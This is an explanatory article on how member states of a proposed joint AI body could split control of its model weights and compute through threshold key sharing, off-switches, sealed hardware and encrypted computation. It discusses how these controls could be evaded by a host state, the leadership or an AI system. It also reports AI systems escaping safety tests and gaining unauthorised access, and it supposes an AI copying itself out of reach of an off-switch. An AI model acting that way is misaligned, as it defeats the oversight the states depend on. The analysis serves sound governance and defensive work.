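# Splitting control of a joint AI body's model weights and computing power among its member states

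## What a joint AI body is and how it could be made to depend on its members

A joint AI body is an organisation that several states set up to develop and run frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) together. People who propose one usually base it on an older venture, often CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Some want to add technical controls to the treaty and voting rule, so that the body could not operate without its members. The states might hold pieces of the key to its models, be able to shut down its data centres, or have to keep renewing the permission its chips need to run. Such a control would give a state leverage if the others ignored its vote.

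No joint body runs a frontier model today. The closest real project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the lab will start with more than €1 billion, and private partners including Schwarz Digits and AMD have pledged an initial €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, for five years. About 11,400 GPUs running continuously would provide that many hours. The lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. EFAI would depend on its members because it would use their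 machines. However, its founders also describe it as an open lab, and if it publishes its models, no state can take them back.

A joint AI body, as the term is used here, builds AI, unlike a supervisor. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI and suggested a new international body. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that this body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. It would train no models, so its members would have no weights to control.

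### Weights, compute and the need for members

The power of a joint AI body would come from two assets, weights and compute. Weights are the numbers that make up a model and are set during training. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, calls them "just a list of numbers". They are a security problem because anyone who can read the list can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model. Weights can't be run without compute. Compute is more useful on its own, because its owner can train a new model, though that takes time, money and expertise.

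Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its weights step by step until its outputs improve. Running a model, or inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and giving it questions or tasks. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users in each country, while training takes a huge, concentrated outlay however few people use the result. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They therefore argue for a partnership of mid-sized powers, none of which could keep up that spending alone.

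A state that wants leverage over the body can have a faster effect by withholding the chips that run the models than by withholding those used for training. The body can then do less work that same day, whereas a shortage of training chips delays the next model but leaves the current ones working.

An ordinary international organisation depends on its members to pay its budget, lend it experts and carry out its decisions. If enough of them stop, it can do little. A joint AI body with its own model weights and computing power could depend on its members much less. It could earn income by selling access to its models, and the models could do much of the work for which it would otherwise hire or borrow people, including some of the research that leads to the next model.

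People disagree about how far this could go. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the extreme case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If the first project to build it goes through a large "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very fast, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative and says its likelihood depends partly on how far the explosion could go without help from outside the project. The technical safeguards would keep that help necessary.

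Even short of the extreme case, members would have a problem if the body stopped needing their money and experts, the two things states most often withhold from international organisations. The body would still need electricity, buildings and replacement chips, all of which are located in or come from some state's territory. Abecassis and colleagues treat this kind of need as a danger. They want their partnership to use as little compute as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership, because renting it builds up vulnerabilities over time. The designers of a dependent body would deliberately create this kind of vulnerability, but give the members control over what the body needs.

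### What states could keep back

The body could encrypt its model weights and split the key needed to read them into shares, one for each member state or the office acting for it. A state could then withhold its share. Unlocking the weights would require a minimum number of key-holders, called the threshold, to act together. In a "6 of 9" arrangement, it would take at least six of the nine key-holders, in any combination.

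Some plans for a shared project work differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of US allies and companies that trains a model on a jointly acquired cluster. Under one option, the partnership then transfers the finished model to a licensed company or public entity in a member state, which offers access to users. This brings the model closer to its users and gives several states the technology. But an entity with a whole copy can run the model without anyone else's share of a key, so the partnership can no longer stop it.

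States could also keep control of the data centres. If the body's chips are in several countries, each host state (a member on whose territory the body has offices or data centres) can cut off the chips within its borders, and the founders might also agree on an off-switch that works across borders. Or the states could control operating licences, which are signed permissions with an expiry date that each chip needs to run normally. A chip whose licence expires without being replaced stops or does only limited work, whereas an off-switch leaves the chips running until a state uses it.

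### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has designed an international AGI project that includes a split key and off-switches. Forethought published the design on 26 January 2026 as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), and MacAskill (2026) posted the same text on a forum the next day as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. He wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on building AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

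The body has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip industry cannot do without them. The founding group excludes Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. Other states and companies can buy equity. Countries that stay outside but agree to stop training frontier models count as "in good standing" and receive some equity and cheap, restricted access to the body's models.

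| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

The second row, originally worded "Other founding members: 15%", gives the combined share of the eight other founders, an average of a little under 2% each. The wording could also be read as 15% each, but the eight would then hold 120% in total, and the four figures add up to 100% only if the founders share the 15%.

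Members vote in proportion to their equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include which values to train into the AI, whether to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), this arrangement is meant to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, let the United States run the project from day to day, and make the project easier for Washington to accept.

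Forethought puts the American share of the votes at 52%, the same as its share of the equity, even though companies hold equity without votes. If non-voting equity is left out of the count, the American share of the votes rises, reaching two-thirds (52 out of 78) once 22% of the equity carries no vote. Only the rule about six of nine founders would then prevent the United States from making any major decision alone. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

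The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train a model using more than 10^27 computing operations in total unless the project approved and could check that the model would not learn to automate AI research.

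Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have "kill switches" that the leadership of every founding member could access. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founder, "if technically feasible", and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to decrypt them. A footnote gives Shamir's scheme, a standard way of splitting a secret, as one method.

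MacAskill justifies both the off-switches and the split weights as a guard against the United States defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. If American soldiers occupied the sites on American soil, they would hold half the chips and one of the nine shares of the key. On paper, the other founders could still keep them from using either the chips or the weights. They could use the off-switches on the occupied buildings, and five of them would have to help before the United States could unlock a stored copy of the weights.

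That depends on several things, some of which the text leaves open. The most important is whether one founder alone can use an off-switch. Every founder's leadership has "access", which could mean that any of them may stop the machines or that all of them must agree. If any one may, New Zealand could halt the largest AI project in the world over an unrelated quarrel, and the United States probably would not agree to that. If all nine must agree, the United States could block a shutdown after its own seizure, which is the one situation the switch is meant for. The required number is presumably somewhere in between, but MacAskill gives a number only for decrypting the weights. It is also unclear whether a switch would stop one data centre or all of them, and whether the machines could start again afterwards.

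Requiring the founders' consent to decrypt the weights raises a similar difficulty. A chip has to use the weights to run the model. If six founders consented once and the model then ran unprotected for a year, soldiers who seized the building in the eleventh month would find readable weights inside. The draft treaty doesn't resolve any of these difficulties. It repeats the rule that half the compute be located in the United States, but mentions neither the off-switches nor the split weights.

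MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the off-switches, so a footnote gives a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member owns a specific fraction of all the project's GPUs and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks that other countries are breaking the agreement. Each founder can therefore act alone, but only on its own property. Frivolous use is unlikely, because a state that destroys its GPUs permanently loses its investment. How much this would hurt the other members depends on the fractions, which the footnote does not give. If the fractions matched equity shares, the eight smaller founders could together destroy between 15% and 22% of the chips, depending on whether later investors also owned some, a loss that a defecting United States could tolerate. If the fractions followed the location of the data centres, the eight could destroy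 half. The weights would be unaffected in either case.

MacAskill describes all of this as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He adds in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the text. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both changes in his views weaken the case for a monopoly.

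In an interview on 6 February 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put a harder objection to MacAskill: a US-led project that eliminates its competitors looks like a perfect set-up for a power grab. MacAskill conceded "a huge tension" and called it the main worry about such a project. He replied that if a joint project does come about, the alternative would probably have been a project run by the US alone. Any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition, but even five countries are unlikely to all do so. That is a fair reply, but it works only if the countries that stay democratic can restrain one that doesn't. Because one country would hold 52% of the votes, much of that restraint would have to come from the split key and the off-switches.

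### Who might turn the body against its members

MacAskill's safeguards are meant to protect against seizure by a host state. A government has police, soldiers and courts, controls the power lines to every data centre on its soil, and can take over a company's staff and offices by law. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a rival scheme in which ordinary corporations build AGI under a government framework. That scheme also aims to reduce the risk of expropriation, and it encourages wide international shareholding in the companies. Split control is well suited to resisting a host state because the other members have strong reasons to withhold their shares of the key, and some of the chips are in places the host's soldiers cannot easily reach.

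Another threat is that the joint body's leadership stops obeying the members. That leadership might be the board, a director with a loyal staff, or the company that does the training. A Forethought note describes this danger for a private developer, whose chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring its demands once AGI exists. The note recommends government control partly for this reason. But a joint project has executives too, and in MacAskill's design a contractor's engineers would handle the weights every day.

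The location of the data centres helps the members in this case, because no host state is on the leadership's side and any of them can send in the police. The members' weakness is that they normally unlock things at the leadership's request. A request to decrypt the weights for a routine upgrade would look the same whether or not the director meant to keep the decrypted copy. Brundage wants security good enough that weights cannot leave a data centre without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved", but this helps against a director only if some of those people can tell a suspicious request from an ordinary one.

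The last possibility is that an AI system acts on its own, against the wishes of both the leadership and the states. Stanciuc reports that the governments that signed the September 2026 statement said capable systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents fall far short of capturing an institution, but they show that AI can get past technical barriers, and every mechanism here is a technical barrier. An AI system has no army or legal authority, but it may not need either. A key that protects the stored weights does nothing to stop a system that is already running. An off-switch could stop it, provided that it has no copy of itself on chips elsewhere. Forethought deals with this danger mainly in other ways. The draft treaty requires extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control, and the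 monopoly is meant to leave time for that testing.

These opponents can also work together. A host government might install a friendly director, or a director might use the body's own AI to find weaknesses in the key-holders' security. For the separate problem of theft by outside states, MacAskill relies on strong information security in general.

### How to judge a mechanism

Whether a member state can restrain the body by refusing to cooperate depends on what the body would lose, how soon, and whether it could get the same thing elsewhere. It also depends on whether the body could defeat the safeguard by breaking the cryptography, tampering with the chips, or bribing or coercing the people who hold the shares.

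Withholding membership fees is the usual way for states to put pressure on an international organisation, but it would have little effect on a joint AI body that sells access to a frontier model. The body would not lose the income until its next budget, perhaps a year later, and it could replace the money with revenue from customers without having to get around any safeguard.

MacAskill lists a refusal to supply GPUs or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, among the threats that other countries could use to bring the United States into the project. A body cut off from this hardware would have great trouble finding a substitute, and software could not quickly provide one. But the chips it already had would keep working, and so would the models running on them, until the hardware wore out or became outdated.

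## Splitting the key to the model's weights among states

MacAskill suggests dividing the weights with a method that Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Shamir started from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. (Nine states with a threshold of six would need 126 locks, and 56 keys each.) Shamir's method sets the same threshold by giving each person one number.

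### How a secret becomes shares

The secret is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. If the curve is a straight line, two people who each know one point on it can together draw the line and find the secret, because only one straight line passes through two given points. Neither can do this alone, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Three points fix a parabola in the same way, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1.

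To split a secret among n holders so that any k of them can recover it, a dealer takes these steps:

1. Choose a prime number p larger than both the secret and n. From here on, all arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p.
2. Pick k − 1 random numbers below p and use them as the coefficients of a polynomial f(x) whose constant term is the secret.
3. Give the first holder f(1), the second f(2), and so on.
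4. Destroy the polynomial.

Suppose the secret is 13, the prime is 17, and any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret. The dealer picks the coefficients 10 and 2 at random, so f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x².

| Holder | f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 11 |

Three holders recover the secret by interpolation. They multiply each share by a number that depends only on which holders are present, then add the results. When holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, the multiplier for holder 1 is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. The same calculation gives −3 for holder 2 and 1 for holder 3. The secret is therefore 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 10 = 13.

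If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they can compute 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 = 3, so they know that the secret is 3 plus the third share, modulo 17. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret. The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so all these values are equally likely, and the two holders know no more about the secret than someone with no shares.

The general proof has the same form. Any k − 1 shares and a guess at the secret together make k points, and exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less passes through them. The dealer was equally likely to have picked the polynomial for any guess, so no calculation can single out the right one, however fast the computer. The encryption of the weights, by contrast, depends on a mathematical problem that a sufficiently capable AI might solve.

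### Splitting the weights or splitting a key

The "parts" that MacAskill would give the founders could be parts of the encrypted weights or parts of a key. The choice greatly affects how much data the founders would have to store and send. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A share in Shamir's scheme is about as large as the secret it comes from, so if the founders split the weights themselves, each of the nine would store a terabyte of what looks like random noise. To rebuild the model, six of them would have to send their shares, six terabytes in total, which would take about 80 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second line.

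The founders could instead encrypt the weights with a 32-byte key and split only the key. Each state would then store about 32 bytes, little enough to write on a slip of paper, and the terabyte of encrypted weights would stay in the body's data centre.

Splitting only the key is far more convenient, but it leaves a complete encrypted copy of the model in one place, and probably more copies elsewhere once the body has made backups. If the key ever leaks, every copy becomes readable, including any that a thief took years earlier. If the weights themselves are split, no such file exists, and a thief would have to take a terabyte from each of six capitals. The founders could get much of that benefit with less storage by using an error-correcting code to turn the encrypted file into nine pieces of about 167 gigabytes each, any six of which are enough to rebuild it. Each state would store one piece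 along with its share of the key.

The founders should not hand out the model's layers as they are. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, tested how well this protects a model. They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, erased one layer or block at a time, and measured how much retraining it took to restore the original performance. The image classifiers needed about 40% as much training as the original, and often much less for a somewhat worse result. The number of missing parameters made little difference. The game-playing agents were harder to restore.

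Martic and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits because an attacker might find a faster way to retrain. Their networks were also tiny by today's standards. If the 40% figure held for the $6.6 billion training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, a state that held all but one layer could complete the model for about $2.6 billion, while a state that held five of six shares in Shamir's scheme would have to train the model from scratch.

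### What a treaty would have to add

The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the whole secret and could keep a copy. States that distrust each other enough to split a key are unlikely to agree on a dealer, so they would have to generate the key jointly. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes how to do this, and some electronic voting systems already use the procedure to keep ballots secret. Each holder picks a random number and splits it as a dealer would, keeping one share and sending one to each of the others. Each then adds the shares it received to the one it kept. The totals are shares of the key, which is the sum of all the random numbers. If three states had picked 4, 6 and 3, the key would be 13, but no person or machine would have calculated it.

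The same procedure produces a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt. The body could use it to encrypt the 32-byte key for each new model without asking the states. This is somewhat less secure, because anyone who could solve the mathematical problem behind the public key could work out the private key without any shares.

A state might also send out false shares, and the others might not notice until they needed them. To prevent this, each state publishes its coefficients in a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse. Each of the other states can use these to compute a scrambled version of the share it should have received, then scramble the share it got and check that the two match.

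This check can fail if enough states collude. Benaloh and colleagues show that in the original version of the protocol, colluding holders can wait until the others have published their values, then choose their own so that the total is a key they already know. Every check by the honest holders still succeeds. The attack works whenever there are fewer honest holders than the threshold, so four colluding states could carry it out in MacAskill's six-of-nine arrangement, although decrypting takes six. A simple fix is to make every state either commit to its values before seeing anyone else's or prove that it knows its own secret number. But a published security proof for one such protocol did not account for this attack, so the founders would need good cryptographers of their own.

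Spies might steal the shares one by one over the years. To guard against this, the holders can refresh the shares, an idea already in Shamir's paper. They add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, which changes every share but not the secret. Adding x + x² to the example turns the shares into 10, 13, 5, 3 and 7. The first three still give the secret, since 3 × 10 − 3 × 13 + 5 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. A thief who combined the first two old shares with the new third one would get 8 instead of 13.

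The members can expel a state by refreshing the shares without it. Decryption then requires six of eight states instead of six of nine, so three states can block it instead of four. But if five of the remaining members kept their old shares, they and the expelled state could still recover the key. Benaloh and colleagues propose keeping shares in secure hardware that signs a statement when it deletes one. Without such hardware, the members would have to trust each other to delete their old shares.

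The last addition concerns how the holders use the key. Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry magnetic cards. Any three cards let a machine rebuild the company's signing key, sign a cheque and then destroy the key. The machine briefly has the whole key, so someone who had tampered with the machine could copy the key.

Threshold decryption avoids this. Suppose a locked file comes with a number R, and opening it requires R¹³, where 13 is the joint key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 send in R⁸, R⁷ and R¹⁰. Anyone can combine these using the multipliers from before: (R⁸)³ ÷ (R⁷)³ × R¹⁰ = R¹³. This opens the file without anyone learning the joint key. Threshold signing similarly combines partial signatures from several states into one ordinary signature, which a chip can check against a single public key.

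### How real key-holders work

All of this assumes that the holders act independently. Benaloh and colleagues looked at several elections with split or guarded keys and found little independence. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the key-holders were ordinary citizens using devices they had been given with the software already installed. The election administrator kept the devices in a safe with thumb drives containing copies of the keys. Swiss Post runs its four key components on four different operating systems, so one software flaw is unlikely to expose them all, but the teams in charge all seem to answer to Swiss Post. States could avoid both weaknesses if each built its own devices and wrote its own software.

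The internet's root key is a more demanding case. The domain name system is the directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of signatures lets computers detect forged entries. The root key is at the top of that chain. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA staff and holds a ceremony four times a year to produce the next three months of signatures. The key sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the module can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

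IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) and slides from RIPE NCC (2020) set out who has to take part:

| Role | What they control | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers, from outside ICANN | Smart cards that activate the module | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery key share holders, also from outside | The key that unlocks the backups | 5 of 7 |
| Safe security controller | The safe that contains the module | 1 |
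| Two designated people | The door of the secure room | Both |

Enough officers must stay while the module is active. Each site keeps encrypted backups in sealed bags, and the recovery holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. Much of the security comes from openness. After the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) made available the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs and the signing computer's operating system.

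These arrangements protect well against a dishonest employee, but they would do much less against a host state. The officers' smart cards stay at the site, in deposit boxes inside a safe, and each officer leaves with only the metal key to a box. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, and IANA publishes it. The other site, where IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) took place, is in Culpeper, Virginia, so both are in the United States. A government that seized either building, opened the safes and drilled three deposit boxes could activate the module without any officer's help.

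According to ICANN slides (2020), staff had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned. Staff considered drilling again when the pandemic stopped travel in spring 2020. The officers for El Segundo lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, according to Domain Incite. ICANN had spread them around the world to make collusion harder, and now could not bring them together. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the cards without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the system.

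In the end, four officers mailed their keys to different IANA employees, who stood in for them while they watched online. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. This was sensible for ICANN, but if the founders of a joint AI body sent their shares to the director's staff in an emergency, they would give up the protection the split was meant to provide.

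States would therefore have to keep their shares at home and use them from there. In 2008, the US government considered a system for the root key that was closer to this than ICANN's, which has a single operator. Under *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, several separate operators would each have held a share of the key itself.

Another reason the root key is easier to look after than a key to model weights is that it only signs, so its owner can replace it if it leaks. A slow replacement is under way now. On DNS-OARC's timetable, the new key appeared in the root zone in January 2025 and was due to start signing in October 2026. The old key was due to be revoked in January 2027, after which computers will reject its signatures. Nobody can revoke a decryption key in this way, because anyone who has it and an old encrypted copy of the weights can read them for good.

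### From encrypted models to model locking

The idea of a model that its operator cannot use alone predates the plans for a joint AI body. In 2017 the researcher Andrew Trask published *Building Safe A.I*, a tutorial with toy code on training a neural network whose weights stay encrypted throughout. The network's predictions are also encrypted, so only the person with the key can read them. Trask presented this as a way to let an AI become extremely intelligent while a human limits what it can do. In a discussion of the tutorial, one reader objected that a superintelligence could probably persuade the key-holder to release it.

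Trask's design had a single key-holder. By October 2018, according to O'Reilly, he was giving a talk on "multiowner governed" AI. Two months later Martic, Trask and colleagues asked whether several parties could train a model together so that each had to consent every time anyone used or trained it. They noted that the parties could share the key to an encrypted model, but considered computing on encrypted weights far too slow for large networks, so they tried dividing up the layers instead.

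OpenMined, the open-source project where Trask worked, later turned to sealed hardware. Its comment to the US government, *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, describes a setup in which a company puts its model in a sealed chip and shares control with a regulator and an ethics committee. The chip runs the model only if two of the three approve.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for pausing AI development worldwide, describes "model locking", which encrypts a model's weights while it is still in training. The chips encrypt the weights before they leave, so the lab can train and test the model but can't deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body issues a key. A more advanced version requires several parties to authorise the release together. This version is much the same as MacAskill's split key, except that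 it starts before the weights have left the chips.

The chips for this don't exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that they need one to five years of research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one possible design, which adds a supervising processor to each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The weights could then be made readable only on other specified chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that restricting a model to certain chips would also make it much easier for inspectors to find out where it is running.

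### What a split key leaves unprotected

A split key protects only copies encrypted with it. Without model locking, the weights are readable throughout training, and engineers regularly save copies in case a machine fails. A memory card can hold a terabyte of weights. A contractor's engineer or a host state's intelligence service that kept one of these copies could use it without anyone's share of the key, and a copy from the last week of training would be almost as good as the finished model. Model locking would remove most of this risk if the chips resisted tampering. But Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that it can't stop the lab that trained a model from misusing it internally, and here that lab is the joint body.

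The protection also ends once the states agree to decrypt the weights, as in the earlier example of soldiers who seize a data centre while the model is running. The officers at a root key ceremony can stay for the whole session, about four hours, and watch staff lock the module away. Only a batch of signatures leaves the room, each valid for no more than 21 days. To supervise a running model as closely, six states would need people on duty day and night.

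Threshold decryption doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't protect weights that the states have already unlocked. It does keep the joint key secret, so the states can safely reuse it for the next model.

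## Running and training a model that no single party may hold

To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chips running a model turn the text so far into numbers and multiply these by the weights of one layer after another. Ordinary chips can do this only with readable weights, so a split key stops protecting a model once it is running.

The founders could accept this and release the weights whenever enough states agree. They could also let only sealed hardware decrypt the weights, compute with weights that stay split or encrypted, or have each state run a different part of the model.

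### Releasing the weights to a data centre

Releasing the weights is the simplest arrangement. The body asks to start a model, six states send their partial decryptions, and a server combines them into the 32-byte key to the weights file. The server then decrypts the file, loads the weights onto its chips and runs the model as usual.

Encrypting the stored weights barely slows a model once it has loaded. In tests of *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for encrypted weights, models typically took two to five times as long as usual to load, but then ran within about 7% of their normal speed. The largest model took 50 seconds to load.

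A leak would expose all the weights, and on an ordinary server the operator, another customer on the same machine or anyone with physical access may be able to read them, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Restarts also cause delays if the body has to ask six states for the key every time a server fails, because users must wait until the states answer. The body could avoid the wait by keeping the key, but then it would no longer need the states to run the model.

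### Decrypting the weights only inside sealed hardware

Sealed hardware is a processor designed so that even its operator cannot read the data inside it. Engineers usually call the protected area a trusted execution environment. In the version Asad and Grunseid tested, an Intel processor and Nvidia AI chips encrypt the server's memory and the links between the chips, using keys the operator never has.

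The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The states could make this a condition for releasing the key:

1. The server starts in sealed mode and creates new encryption keys inside its processors.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single line. The processor and the AI chips then sign reports with keys that their manufacturers vouch for.
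3. Each state's office checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software its own experts have reviewed.
4. Six offices send partial decryptions, encrypted so that only this server can read them.
5. The server combines them inside the sealed area, decrypts the weights and starts the model.

The key exists only in the server's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. After a power cut, the server has to restart from the first step, and the states can refuse. The states' experts would have to check that the software never saves the key to a disk.

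Soldiers who seized a data centre could keep the power on and go on using the model, because the states can't take back a key they have already released. But as long as the seal held, the soldiers could not copy the weights or start the model on more machines. Chips that need renewed permission are meant to stop them from continuing to use it.

#### What it costs

The slowdown is small on current chips. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput on Nvidia's H100, and the loss shrank as the chips handled longer inputs and more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a loss of only 1–3% with well-configured software. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight.

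In sealed mode, the chips calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the delay comes from encrypted communication. Each command from the main processor to an AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer. One widely used program sends about 185 commands per step of text generation, which adds more than two milliseconds. The speed of a small model running on it fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. Without such fixes, Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30–40%.

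The tests covered a single server with eight B200 chips. In sealed mode, the chips can't use the fast direct connection to chips in other servers, so the data must go through the main processors. Running a model may not require that connection, because the eight chips together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each. Training a frontier model takes many servers, so losing the direct connection would matter much more.

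#### How well the seal holds

Asad and Grunseid assumed that the hardware was secure. Published attacks suggest that it is most vulnerable to someone with physical access to the server. Since 2025, academic researchers have shown several times that a cheap device placed between a processor and its memory can defeat the hardware's protection. In some cases they extracted the key that the processor uses to sign attestations. Chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand such attacks.

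A stolen signing key is worse than a leak from one machine. The thief could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one and get the states to send it the key to the weights. The states could reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from registered chips in buildings where they have inspectors, though a host state that seized the building could keep the inspectors out.

The manufacturers are another weak point. Every attestation ultimately relies on a key that belongs to Intel or Nvidia, and both are American companies. If the United States forced them to vouch for a false report, the other eight founders could not tell from the report itself. This is a serious flaw because MacAskill wants the split key mainly as protection against the United States.

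Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, doubt that commercial designs would satisfy rival states, because manufacturers design them for lower stakes, rush them to market, and sell them to buyers who can't judge their security well. States may also fear hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

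Aarne and Petrie suggest that states design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. If the states can't cooperate that closely, two blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different outputs. Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof enclosure for the other's chips, since the builder would want an enclosure that the other bloc could not open. They think duplicating the security parts might raise the cost of those parts from 5% to 10% of the total, which a project of this importance could afford.

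Software may be easier to secure than hardware. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, says a US defence research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017 showed that software without exploitable bugs is possible. He is less sure about physical attacks. His design surrounds the chips with sensors for heat, force and electrical interference, and generates noise to mask any signals that escape. If the sensors detect tampering, the hardware destroys the means of recovering its memory keys. Dalrymple thinks this should be physically possible but says parts of the problem remain unsolved.

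### Computing without ever assembling the weights

Cryptography offers two ways to run a model without readable weights anywhere. Neither depends on a sealed chip.

#### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate with numbers that none of them knows. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes a two-party version in which each secret number is the sum of two random-looking shares, one held by each party. A weight of 6 might be split into 50 and −44. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares without communicating with the other.

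Multiplication takes more work. Suppose the parties want to multiply 6 by 4. Beforehand, they have received shares of two random numbers, say 5 and 9, and of their product, 45. They now reveal only the differences 6 − 5 = 1 and 4 − 9 = −5, which tell them nothing because 5 and 9 were random and remain secret. The answer is

45 + 1 × 9 + (−5) × 5 + 1 × (−5) = 24.

Each party can work out its own share of this sum, so nobody learns the 6, the 4 or the 24. For each multiplication, the parties need new random numbers and have to exchange messages. Functions that can't be built from a few additions and multiplications take still more messages or much more preparation.

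With Shamir's shares, nine states could do the same. They could multiply their shares directly, but a six-of-nine split uses polynomials of degree 5, and the product of two of these has degree 10, so recovering the result would take eleven states. With random numbers prepared in advance, six states are enough, but a dealer who prepared those numbers could use them to unmask the weights. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests with 11 to 63 parties, so nine is not too many in principle.

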